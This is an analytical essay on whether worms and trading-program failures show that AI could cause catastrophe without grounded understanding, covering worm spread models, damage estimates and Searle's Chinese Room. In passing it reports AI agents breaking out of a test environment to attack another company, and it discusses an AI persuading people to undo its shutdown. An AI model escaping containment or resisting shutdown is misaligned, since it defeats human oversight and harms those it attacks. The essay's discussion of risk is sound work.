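# Where the comparison between simple harmful software and catastrophic AI breaks down

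## What the comparison with worms and trading programs is meant to show

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program he had written to gauge the size of the early internet. Within hours it had copied itself to some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network, according to Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*. On 6 May 2010, during what traders call the Flash Crash, a program was selling stock-index futures for a large investor while other firms' programs traded the contracts back and forth among themselves, and prices spiralled down. About a trillion dollars of market value had vanished at the lowest point, though most of it soon returned, according to a passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted in *Superintelligence*, Grossi's (2016) essay on Bostrom's book of the same name.

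Some writers on the dangers of AI argue that AI could be catastrophic without understanding anything, because simpler software has already done great damage that way. The Morris worm had no model of the people whose work it stopped, and the trading programs had no model of the economy. Critics reply that the damage was limited, and that a catastrophe would take a kind of planning that only a system with a grasp of the physical world could do. Defenders answer that the results matter, not whether the abilities behind them count as understanding.

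### Terms

*Simple software* here means a program that follows rules its programmers set and forms no plans of its own. Examples are a classic *worm*, which is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without a user's help, and a program that routes share orders to an exchange.

*Grounding* is the link between a system's internal symbols or states and the things in the world they are about. On a World Economic Forum podcast, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described an example of a system without it, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Such an algorithm has a click history for each person, which lists the last hundred or thousand items and whether the person clicked on each one, but nothing in the program stands for a human being.

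*Embodiment* means having a body that senses and acts. Some writers hold that a body is the only source of grounding, others that it is one of several. Embodiment differs from having physical effects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI might lead to extinction or collapse, treats a robotic body as one channel of influence alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators.

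The word *understanding* causes most of the confusion, because people use it in two senses. It can mean an inner state, such as real meaning, belief or consciousness, or it can mean the competence of having a model of the world that supports correct action in new cases. A navigation program that finds a way round a closed road has a little of this competence, whether or not it has an inner life. The same distinction applies to animals. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, separates the question of whether a dog really understands things from the question of whether it has subjective experiences. The book, which argues that advanced AI would cause human extinction, rests its case on intelligence and leaves consciousness out.

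*Capability* is what a system can reliably bring about, measured by results rather than by its internal workings. It belongs to the whole deployed system, not only to the model. Sienicki and Sienicki note that access to a database or an outside service can change what a deployed system achieves without changing the model.

*Catastrophe* means harm on the scale of hundreds of millions of deaths, or the permanent loss of human control. Extinction is the extreme case. The threshold is deliberately high and excludes many disasters that would fill the news for years. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming that one level of harm leads to the next. They point out that financial collapse, failed communications or a regional war does not imply that everyone dies, because people live far apart, in different circumstances, and some of them adapt.

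### Three uses of the comparison

The comparison can serve as an existence proof, a way to shift the burden of proof, or a forecast. Writers often switch between these uses without saying so, and evidence that settles one may have little bearing on another.

An existence proof shows that something is possible by giving an example of it. Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, used trading failures this way in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet* (2014), an essay for the Wall Street Journal. He thought the danger to the species was many decades off. His nearer worry was that a machine need not be superintelligent to do a lot of damage "if it is sufficiently empowered" (reproduced in OODA Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat Yet*, 2015). His example was flash crashes, in which minor bugs had cost hundreds of millions of dollars in minutes. Grossi takes a similar lesson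 from Bostrom's account of the 2010 flash crash. He writes that the algorithms were boring and unconscious, and that danger requires no malicious intent "or any intent whatsoever".

The argument holds so far. The claim that a thing must understand what it is doing to cause serious harm is universal, so a single counterexample, such as the Morris worm, refutes it. It doesn't matter how typical the worm was, how closely it resembles a modern AI system, or what its author intended.

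But the proof refutes only the claim that serious harm requires understanding. The worm is not a counterexample to the claim that catastrophe requires understanding, because it caused no catastrophe. Critics can accept that software without understanding causes harm every week and still hold, without contradicting themselves, that it cannot cause a catastrophe.

The burden-shifting use responds to people who say, as they often do, that there is nothing to fear because the machine understands nothing. Someone who has just heard about the worm can fairly ask what would stop a machine that understands nothing from doing harm. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) make the objection in general terms, without using the worm as an example. They group together arguments that nobody need worry because some question, such as one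 about intelligence or consciousness, is still open, and they reply that ignorance is a poor ground for confidence.

That is right, but it shifts the burden of proof only slightly. The person who offered the reassurance must now explain what would limit the damage, but does not have to disprove catastrophe. Whoever predicts a catastrophe still has to show how it would happen. Sienicki and Sienicki take the danger seriously, but they note that aircraft crash and financial algorithms amplify instability, and that none of this establishes that AI is an exceptional threat. They break the path to an existential outcome into steps: a hazardous process starts, it has real effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale disaster follows, and recovery fails too. Each step needs its own evidence, and a worm provides evidence only about the early ones.

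The strongest claim drawn from the comparison is a forecast that AI will cause the same kind of harm as worms and trading programs, but on a larger scale. George Dvorsky makes this forecast explicitly in Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*. He cites the Morris worm and the Flash Crash, and concludes that narrow systems with no common sense could knock out an electric grid or damage nuclear plants, probably by the 2040s. His "catastrophe" is smaller than the one defined above, since he expects such a disaster to be containable, "but just barely". He attributes the risk to automatic systems that act faster than people can follow, and to infrastructure that becomes more fragile as it grows more interconnected.

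A forecast based on past harmful software holds only if whatever caused the damage then is also at work in advanced AI, and if whatever stopped the damage will be missing or weaker. Both conditions are open to dispute. *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews worms and viruses from the Morris worm to WannaCry in 2017 and argues that an advanced AI would be as hard to stamp out, since AI models are also just files that anyone can copy. A commenter objects that a typical virus takes up a few megabytes, whereas the full version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model, takes up 400 gigabytes and would not fit on a typical laptop. If viruses could hide and spread because they were small, then one cause of the earlier damage is absent in the case of AI. The objection does not affect the post's other arguments, such as the suggestion that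 an AI might persuade people to restart it. But viruses give that suggestion little support, because the ones that depended on people only needed them to click on an attachment, which is much easier than persuading an administrator to undo a shutdown.

The same worm can even support opposite forecasts. In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, called it the most consequential hack since the Morris worm. Silicon Prairies takes up his comparison and argues that the 1988 accident frightened institutions into preparing for deliberate attacks, and that the 2026 one could do the same. Dvorsky predicts something worse based on how the worm spread, while Silicon Prairies predicts better defences based on how people responded,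 so the similarity between the cases is not enough to show which forecast is right.

Russell makes a different kind of forecast, about social-media algorithms. These are not quite simple software, because they learn their policy from data, but they resemble worms in having no notion of what they affect. He argues that they have learned to nudge people into becoming more predictable clickers, though he admits that the outside evidence is suggestive and not conclusive, since the companies keep the data to themselves. Future algorithms that represent people as having minds and particular weaknesses "could be much more effective", so that better AI brings worse outcomes. On this account, a machine can do harm without understanding people, and becomes more dangerous as it understands them better. A critic who thinks that harm on the largest scale requires a grasp of the world could agree with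 much of that.

### The critic's argument

The reply to the comparison comes from the *grounding critic*, someone who holds that catastrophic AI would need grounded understanding and that present kinds of AI lack it.

1. The damage from worms and trading programs was bounded because the software was brittle. *Bounded* harm stops at a limit, whether the number of exposed targets, money, safeguards or human response sets it. *Brittle* software fails when conditions differ from those it was built for.
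2. A catastrophe needs new, adaptive planning in the physical world: choosing a sequence of steps toward a goal, and revising it when a step fails or an opponent responds.
3. Such planning needs grounded understanding.
4. The AI in question lacks grounded understanding.
5. So the comparison gives no support to the claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

This argument is a reconstruction from several writers, including the philosopher John Searle, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. No single writer sets it out in this form, and each of them might reject a part of it that another would defend.

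The conclusion (5) challenges the forecast but not the existence proof, which a careful critic has no reason to resist. If premises 2 to 4 are true, they also imply, without any appeal to worms, that the AI in question could not plan and carry out a catastrophe by itself. They do not rule out a person planning one and using the AI as a tool, because the person would then supply the grasp of the world. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy make this point when they write that the right machine in the wrong hands is a disaster.

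For the argument to work, "understanding" must also mean the same thing in premises 3 and 4. If it means an inner state, many people will grant that present AI lacks it, but it is hard to see why planning should require it, since a plan can work whether or not any experience accompanies it. If it means a competence, premise 3 is close to true by definition, because revising a plan in a changing world is a case of acting correctly in new situations. Premise 4 then becomes an empirical claim about particular systems, which tests can refute and which may hold for one year's models and fail for the next. The argument is weakest when it relies on the inner-state sense for premise 4 and the competence sense for premise 3.

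Opponents reject different steps of the argument. Those who deny that planning needs grounded understanding (3) usually take "understanding" to mean an inner state. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a sudden loss of control in which a single AI makes and executes plans that end in disaster. The scenario requires the AI to be competent but not to intend anything. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* likewise attributes the danger to systems that pursue badly chosen goals, not to consciousness. Both accounts can be right without refuting a critic who takes "understanding" to mean competence, because a system competent enough to carry out those plans would already have the understanding the critic says it needs.

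The claim that the AI in question lacks understanding (4) can mean that it always will or only that it does for now. A reply to Dvorsky in Mind Matters, an outlet for commentary on natural and artificial intelligence, makes the permanent claim, on the grounds that programs only follow algorithms and understanding is not algorithmic, so no program will ever understand what it does. Russell expects algorithms that know people exist, which amounts to denying the permanent claim if understanding means competence. A critic who speaks only of today's systems makes a more modest claim, but it is less reassuring because engineers may fix the defect.

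Two groups of critics dispute the premise about planning in the physical world (2). Some accept that a catastrophe would require planning but doubt that it would require physical skill. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that AIs able to hack computer systems or create bioweapons would be a grave danger "even if they couldn't iron a shirt". Others doubt that a planner is necessary. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that in a sufficiently vulnerable system, one consequential action could start failures that spread through existing dependencies without an AI directing them. They add that anyone who claims this is possible must specify the action, how the failure spreads and which barriers fail.

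The brittleness premise (1) combines a fact, that the harm stopped, with an explanation, that it stopped because the software was brittle. Bostrom's account of the Flash Crash points to a different explanation, that an automatic safeguard halted trading for five seconds and prices steadied when trading resumed. An opponent could also accept that worms were brittle but attribute this to their fixed code, which newer malware need not share. Page (2026), in *You can't patch your way out of it*, reports on a worm that researchers built to spread between devices without human guidance, with AI making decisions that human hackers would traditionally make. Not every expert she consulted saw cause for panic.

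## What past worms and trading failures did, and what stopped them

The damage from worms and trading programs stopped in every well-known case, but for different reasons. Some of the programs failed because they were brittle, and the critic's argument begins with the claim that this is why the damage was limited. Patches, trading halts and luck stopped others, and the SQL Slammer worm stopped growing because it had already infected nearly every machine it could.

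### The Morris worm and SQL Slammer

Gizmodo recounts that the Morris worm got into machines through known vulnerabilities in common utility programs for the Unix operating system. Copies piled up on the same machines until they were too slow to use, although the worm contained nothing designed to destroy data. The disruption lasted for days and ended when administrators disconnected their machines, removed the worm and fixed the vulnerabilities. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, then funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to anticipate and respond to such attacks.

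SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, spread too fast for that kind of response. It began infecting machines shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software for which Microsoft had already released a patch. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its growth from network traffic, including a complete log of the packets that reached an unused network at the University of Wisconsin. In the first minute, infections doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the worm had reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines.

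Slammer spread quickly because it was simple. The program was only 376 bytes and fitted in a single packet. An infected machine sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, so the number of infected machines doubled only every 37 minutes. Code Red still infected over 359,000 machines, probably more than Slammer, which infected at least 75,000.

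Slammer did its damage only through the traffic it generated. Airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed. The same team's journal article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), adds that data-entry terminals for the emergency telephone service in Bellevue, Washington, stopped working. Most of the trouble began inside the affected organisations, where a few infected machines sent more packets than the outgoing link could carry, cutting off every other computer at the site.

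### How far a worm can spread

A simple equation, borrowed from the study of epidemics, describes this kind of growth:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

Here I is the number of infected machines and N the number of vulnerable ones. The spreading rate β is the number of machines that one infected machine would take over per unit of time if all the other vulnerable ones were still uninfected. The factor (1 − I/N) is the share of vulnerable machines still uninfected. As it shrinks, more of the worm's attempts reach machines that are already infected. The last term subtracts the machines that people clean or patch, at a rate γ.

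Growth stops when new infections and cleaning balance, so that dI/dt is zero. Dividing by I gives β(1 − I/N) = γ, and rearranging gives the ceiling:

I = N(1 − γ/β)

If people clean machines faster than the worm takes them over (γ greater than β), the ceiling falls below zero and the outbreak dies out.

Cleaning infected machines can do little against a worm as fast as Slammer. Early on, when I is tiny compared with N, the infected population grows exponentially at the rate β − γ, doubling every ln 2/(β − γ). Nobody was cleaning machines in the first minute, so γ was effectively zero, and a doubling time of 8.5 seconds implies a β of about 0.082 per second, or 4.9 per minute. Moore and colleagues give 7 per minute, which works out at one new victim per infected machine every 8.5 seconds. The equation gives a lower rate for the same doubling time because it assumes that each new victim starts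 infecting others at once.

With γ at zero, the ceiling is N, or about 75,000 machines. If administrators had cleaned half of the infected machines every hour, the ceiling would have dropped by about a quarter of one per cent, or fewer than 200 machines. To halve it, they would have had to clean each machine an average of 25 seconds after its infection, and to prevent the outbreak, about 12 seconds after. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved their networks, but by then almost every susceptible machine was infected.

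Patching in advance works much better. Each patched machine reduces N, which lowers the maximum number of infections. Patching also slows a worm that guesses addresses at random, because fewer of its guesses reach a vulnerable machine. In the early phase, each copy of Slammer sent about 4,000 packets a second to random addresses. About 75,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so each copy made about 0.07 hits per second, close to the 0.082 derived from the doubling time.

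The equation treats β as constant, so it holds only for the first few minutes. It predicts that the worm, starting from one machine, will reach 90 per cent of its targets in under three minutes. If all 75,000 copies had kept up the early pace of each copy, they would have sent 300 million packets a second. The actual total levelled off at about 55 million after some three minutes, because infected machines were competing for the same connections and some networks had failed under the load. Saturation slowed the worm but saved few machines, because a slower worm still finds its targets eventually if nobody removes it.

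The Slammer worm is evidence against the view that brittleness limits harm. It was brittle in the sense that its single exploit failed against every machine without the matching flaw. It was also badly written, with mistakes in the random-number generator that kept any one copy from reaching more than part of the internet. But different copies started from different points and together covered all of it, so the mistakes did little to reduce the worm's reach.

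The ceiling also applies only to the number of machines infected, not to how much harm each infection does. In the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) announcement of the study, co-author Nicholas Weaver pointed out that a slightly larger version of the worm could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. That version would have reached about as many machines and done far more damage.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

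The two worms of 2017 destroyed data. Both used EternalBlue, an *exploit* (code that uses a software flaw) that the US National Security Agency had developed by 2012. It attacked an old file-sharing protocol in Windows and gave the attacker full control of a machine without the user clicking on anything. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole it and published it on 14 April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a patch.

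*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the fullest account of what followed. North Korean hackers released WannaCry on 12 May. It searched the local network and random internet addresses for vulnerable machines, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 systems in roughly seven hours. Then Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noticed that the program tried to contact a gibberish web address and did not encrypt files if the address responded. He registered the address for a small fee, and the worm did little damage after that. Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why it contained this kill switch. Hutchins has suggested that the worm escaped earlier than its creators intended.

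Russian hackers released NotPetya on 27 June by planting it in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80 per cent of Ukrainian firms used. It spread only within an organisation's network, but reached other countries through the networks of companies with offices in Ukraine. It could infect even patched machines, because it collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others. It displayed a ransom message, but victims had no way to recover their files. The shipping company Maersk came close to losing all its data, and recovered because a blackout had spared one backup server in Ghana.

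Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, and both figures are rough. The NotPetya figure rests mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues. They added $1.8 billion in losses at eight firms to a $7.3 billion fall in revenue among companies further down those firms' supply chains. Some of that revenue may have gone to competitors, and the study left out Ukrainian companies, which had most of the infections. A cruder method, based on a Ukrainian minister's estimate of the cost to his country, gives only $2.6 billion. For WannaCry, extrapolating from the cost to English hospitals gives about $1 billion, and assuming each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection gives an upper limit of $4 billion.

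Even so, these may be the two most expensive cyberattacks ever, and both could easily have been worse. WannaCry could have had no kill switch. NotPetya could have spread between networks as WannaCry did, which would have taken only a small change to the code. Either could have used a flaw that had no patch.

To estimate the worst case, Halstead and Righetti first assumed that WannaCry kept doubling every 1.2 hours, as it had before the kill switch. After 13 more hours it would have infected 444 million machines and cost $3.9 trillion. They think this is far too high, and the growth equation helps show why. Steady doubling leaves out the term (1 − I/N), and only about 400 million machines were running a vulnerable version of Windows. It also leaves out γ, the rate at which machines are disconnected or cleaned, which matters more for WannaCry than for the faster Slammer. People could have stopped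 WannaCry by disconnecting or cleaning each machine within about an hour and three-quarters of its infection, by the same arithmetic as for Slammer. That would have been hard but physically possible. Damage also rises more slowly than infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to close.

The insurer Lloyd's modelled a similar worm in 2019 and estimated losses of $85 billion to $193 billion, with tens of millions of machines infected. From this and other evidence, Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case WannaCry or NotPetya would have caused about $100 billion in losses in 2017. Defences have improved since then. Modern security software looks for suspicious behaviour, such as one machine scanning a whole network, so it may catch a worm no one has seen before. For a major worm released today, Halstead and Righetti use a range of $10 billion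 to $150 billion.

### Why such worms became rare

Before 2005, large worms were common, and lone hackers wrote many of them. Of the 17 major worms between 1998 and 2023 in the dataset Halstead and Righetti use, only WannaCry and NotPetya date from after 2009, and states were behind both. Most of the early worms travelled by email and needed someone to open an attachment. Better spam filters and automatic updates made it harder for them to spread. When Microsoft made automatic updates the default on Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5 to 90 per cent.

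They argue that a worm now needs an "elite exploit", which they define as one that works without any action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely with at least an administrator's powers, and is effective against more than 10 million systems. Such exploits are scarce. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, and brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for comparable ones, whereas a ransomware or wiping program to pair with one costs about $1,000. The argument also fits the timing in 2017, when two destructive worms appeared within about ten weeks of EternalBlue's leak, after years without any on that scale.

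Halstead and Righetti acknowledge a gap in that evidence. After the leak, anyone could download EternalBlue, and lone hackers far outnumber states, yet states wrote both of the destructive worms. So the rest of the work must also have been hard, at least in the few months before most users installed the patch. Even WannaCry, which a state's hackers wrote, contained many errors. An AI that could only write exploits would remove a lone hacker's largest obstacle but leave a smaller one, though an AI good at writing exploits would probably also be good at writing worms.

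### What experts expected AI help to change

To find out how much that would matter, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They asked respondents to suppose that anyone could download an AI with no safeguards against misuse, and that it enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work.

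Under that assumption, the median expert put the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 at 41 per cent, about three and a half times as high as without the AI advance. The median superforecaster put it at 15 per cent, a threefold rise. Expected damage from all such worms that year rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion for the experts, and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the superforecasters. A separate calculation multiplied estimates of attackers' abilities and willingness by the likely damage, and gave roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in additional damage from the first major worm alone.

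Each of these numbers deserves little weight on its own. Twenty-one people took part in the first round, in July and August 2025, and 17 in the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, only four of whom were experts. The researchers chose experts they could easily reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study. Halstead and Righetti themselves find the estimates of current damage implausible, because they are about ten times the historical average of $1 billion a year. The relative increases are more believable, because they fit other evidence that exploits are the bottleneck.

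The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that keeping such an AI behind a company's safeguards would lower the risk, as would giving trusted defenders a four-month head start. Respondents disagreed widely about how much these measures would help, and several doubted that four months was long enough.

The survey also predates Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos. When respondents answered, the leading models were good at finding flaws but weak at writing exploits for them. The median expert did not expect AI to provide the assumed level of help until 2031, and the median superforecaster until 2029. Mythos is much better at writing exploits than earlier models, and Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative. They do not think AI had reached the assumed level when they published, because nobody had released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards against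 hacking. But they find it hard to rule out that such a version would reach it.

Their model counts only economic losses, and it excludes physical damage and worms that rewrite themselves after release.

### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

Trading programs do harm differently, because each one reacts to prices that the others have just moved. In the Flash Crash, the Dow Jones index fell by more than 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, in roughly five minutes. According to Gizmodo, US regulators concluded that high-speed trading programs had made the fall worse by selling aggressively to shed their holdings and then withdrawing from the market. The index regained about 600 points within 20 minutes.

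The trading programs were reacting to one another in fractions of a second, so the five-second halt that Bostrom describes could interrupt the spiral and let buyers return. A futures exchange can halt trading because every order passes through it. The internet has no central point like this, so defenders facing Slammer had to act site by site.

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, had no such automatic stop on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed new order-routing software but missed one server, where incoming orders set off old code that the firm no longer used. The old code did not register when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders to the market. Knight lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes before its staff shut the system down, and it survived only because outside investors put in money. If the staff had taken longer, the firm would eventually have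 had to stop trading because it could not pay for its trades.

Knight's program was so brittle that it failed when conditions on one server differed from those it was built for, and that failure caused the loss. In the Flash Crash, programs that worked on ordinary days similarly made an unusual day worse. In both cases brittleness helped to start the harm, and people or safeguards had to end it, whereas the critic treats brittleness as a reason why harm stays small.

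### Stuxnet

Unlike these programs, the Stuxnet worm physically destroyed equipment. The United States and Israel built it to sabotage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. It spread through computers without harming them and attacked only when it detected the Siemens control systems that the plant used. According to Halstead and Righetti, it may have set Iran's enrichment programme back by several months.

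The program contained only the information about centrifuges that its builders had written into it, and that information was expensive to get. Estimates for the malware and its exploits run from $3 million to $20 million in 2005 dollars, but the head of the CIA at the time put the whole operation at $1 billion to $2 billion, including spies on the ground and mock centrifuges for testing the code. On those figures, the software accounted for at most about 2 per cent of the cost. Much of the rest was spent finding out how the real equipment worked and whether the attack would work on it.

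Stuxnet therefore gives some support to both sides. A program with no understanding of the physical world did precise physical damage, but the people who planned the attack needed detailed knowledge of one particular plant and had to test their plan on copies of its machines. This suggests that somebody has to have that understanding, and a critic can fairly say that an AI acting alone would have to acquire it.

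### Which limits came from the software

The table sorts what limited the damage in each accident and attack except Stuxnet, whose builders meant it to hit a single target. "Luck" covers any limit that no defender arranged, including the aims of the people who wrote the program.

| Case | The software | Safeguards and human response | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | A few Unix flaws | Administrators disconnected and cleaned machines | The author meant no harm |
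| SQL Slammer | One flaw in one product | An earlier patch; filters came too late | No destructive code |
| WannaCry | One leaked exploit; coding errors | A patch two months old; newer versions of Windows | The kill switch |
| NotPetya | Entry through one accounting program | The same patch, which stolen passwords partly defeated | The authors were aiming at Ukraine |
| Flash Crash | None | Five-second halt; returning buyers | None obvious |
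| Knight Capital | None | Staff shut the system down | Investors came forward |

The software column comes closest to what the critic means by brittleness. Each worm carried a fixed set of methods and could not devise another when it reached a machine where none of them worked, which kept N small. The fixed methods were only part of the explanation, because the number of machines they worked on depended heavily on how many people had installed a patch. Worms driven by language models may not be limited to a fixed set of methods.

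Luck limited the damage more than the critic's argument allows. If Halstead and Righetti are right about the worst case, the kill switch and the decision to target Ukraine kept the damage to a tenth or less of what it might have been. Neither depended on what the software could understand, and a future attacker might leave out the kill switch and target everyone.

The critic has a stronger argument about the size of the harm. A loss of $100 billion is a little over 0.1% of world output in 2017. Without the assumed advance in AI, the survey's respondents put the chance of worms causing between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026 at only about 0.1%. Even a loss of that size would be a financial disaster, far less severe than hundreds of millions of deaths.

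## The case that catastrophe needs grounded understanding

A grounding critic could argue that even the worst worms fell far short of catastrophe because they did not understand what they were attacking, and that harm on the largest scale requires such understanding. Writers who hold views of this kind disagree about what that understanding is. The philosopher John Searle holds that it depends on consciousness, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun treat it as working knowledge of how the world behaves. Johannes Jaeger, who argues from biology, holds that it belongs to living things. All of them were writing about advanced AI, so applying their arguments to worms is an inference.

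### Searle and the Chinese Room

In October 2014, Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the New York Review of Books and dismissed the idea that computers might rise up and kill us. He argued that such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*).

The review rests on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that Searle first published in 1980. He retold it in Scientific American in 1990, and MIT's *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (2015) reprints much of that version. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book that tells him which symbols to put together, identifying them only by their shapes. People outside hand in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to hand back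 answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. He might reply that his favourite colour is blue without knowing that he was asked a question. The rule book corresponds to a program and Searle to the computer running it, yet he understands no Chinese.

Searle built an argument on this with three premises:

1. Programs are formal. They manipulate symbols by rules that take no account of what the symbols mean (*syntax*).
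2. Minds have contents, such as thoughts about an election (*semantics*).
3. Syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.

Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. The Chinese room supports his third premise. He added that an onlooker could read the same symbols as moves in a chess game or as stock-market predictions, so the symbols alone don't determine what they are about. He thought the argument applied to neural networks too. He imagined a hall full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one node in a network, and pointed out that nobody in the hall would understand Chinese either. If the argument works, it therefore also applies to today's language models.

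One objection is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and the symbols and work outside the room. The system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who shakes a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic. Searle replied that physicists explain light by what electromagnetic waves cause, whereas symbols, considered purely as symbols, cause nothing except the next step of the program.

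A third objection is that if the computer were put in a robot with cameras and arms, its symbols would be causally connected to the things they stand for. Many people would call that grounding. Searle thought this missed his point, because the program would still only be manipulating symbols. So he was not asking for the practical knowledge that other critics say is missing. On his view, a robot that had worked in the world for years without a mistake would understand nothing if all it did was run a program.

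Searle did not think minds had to be biological. In the 1980 paper, excerpted in MIT's *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, he allowed that a machine could think if it had causal powers equivalent to a brain's. In the 2014 review he used the example of an artificial heart, which has to pump blood, unlike a computer model of a heart. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes the passage and objects that copying is a matter of degree, since an artificial heart reproduces only some of what a real heart does.

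### What a machine without a mind could still do

Even if Searle is right, it is hard to name anything that the machine would fail to do. By assumption, the room answers as a native speaker would. Someone outside could ask how to get a shipment past a closed port, then return the next day to report that the first suggestion had failed and ask for another. The people outside could carry out and revise a plan without anyone in the room understanding a word. The mathematician Olle Häggström reports in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* that Searle went further, admitting that the Chinese Room does not rule out a program on a silicon chip that could, in principle, duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain.

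Searle asked in the review why appropriate behaviour isn't enough, and agreed that it is enough for flying aircraft, driving cars and winning at chess. He thought a malicious superintelligence was different because its malice would have to be real, and it couldn't have real malice without consciousness.

Searle may be right about malice, but few of the people he was answering had predicted any. Bostrom's book takes no position on whether a superintelligence would be conscious, and Russell, in his reply to Brooks and others, worried about machines that make very effective decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective. Searle also found it easy to imagine robots that a conscious person had programmed to kill every human in sight. Those robots would feel no malice either, but they could still cause a catastrophe. His reassurance therefore covers only machines that set out to destroy us on their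 own initiative, and even then it is about how to describe them rather than what they would do.

A program could keep acting without real motivation, though a defender of Searle might say it would never start anything. The man in the room needs no motive of his own to answer the next question, and a program that feeds its output back in as a new question doesn't need anyone to keep asking. A contributor to *Searle vs Bostrom*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Searle compared a laptop's spell-checker with human thought to argue that no computer has psychological states. The two are different, but that doesn't show that every possible program is like a spell-checker.

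### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Brooks joined the same debate in 2014 with a blog post called "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat". MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes it at length in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. Brooks thought that people had mistaken fast progress in one aspect of AI for progress towards machines that understand the world. He compared AI with winged aircraft, which engineers had been building for over a century before they got one to land on a branch as birds do. Faster computers helped, but the engineers also had to work out the mathematics of how a wing stalls. He expected that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years would bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard".

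Some of Brooks's vocabulary, such as "sentient" and "volitional", could be Searle's, but his aircraft example is about performance. Nobody needs a theory of consciousness to see whether a plane has landed on a branch, so on this reading Brooks was making a claim that tests could refute. His claim about timing was less secure. He cited a review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which had found experts no more reliable than anyone else, and concluded that nobody knows when such AI will arrive. Sotala replied that if nobody knows, nobody should be confident that it is far away.

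Mitchell told The Hub (2023), a Canadian outlet, that she did not think language models could have the same kind of knowledge as people, because they only absorb language passively. People have bodies, she said, and from infancy they act on the world to find out how it works. They learn a great deal about objects and one another that never appears on Wikipedia or in the other text that the models learn from. The interview took place before a public debate in Toronto in which she and LeCun argued that AI does not pose an existential threat.

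Mitchell gave a historical example in a later conversation with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, published as *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*. In the 1980s, "knowledge engineers" interviewed doctors and other professionals and tried to turn their expertise into rules for a program. People expected these programs to replace doctors, but the programs did not, because professionals rely on knowledge they cannot put into words and may not realise they have. She added that current systems lacked metacognition (an awareness of how reliable their own thoughts are) and had no memory of their past experiences unless someone gave them access to a record.

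Narayanan tested new chatbots by asking each one to play rock-paper-scissors and to go first. Once it had named its choice, he named whatever beat it, so he won every round. When he asked how he kept winning, the chatbot would answer that he must be good at reading robot minds. Almost none of them identified the real reason, which was that they revealed their choice before he made his. The chatbots could talk fluently about the game but had no working understanding of their own situation.

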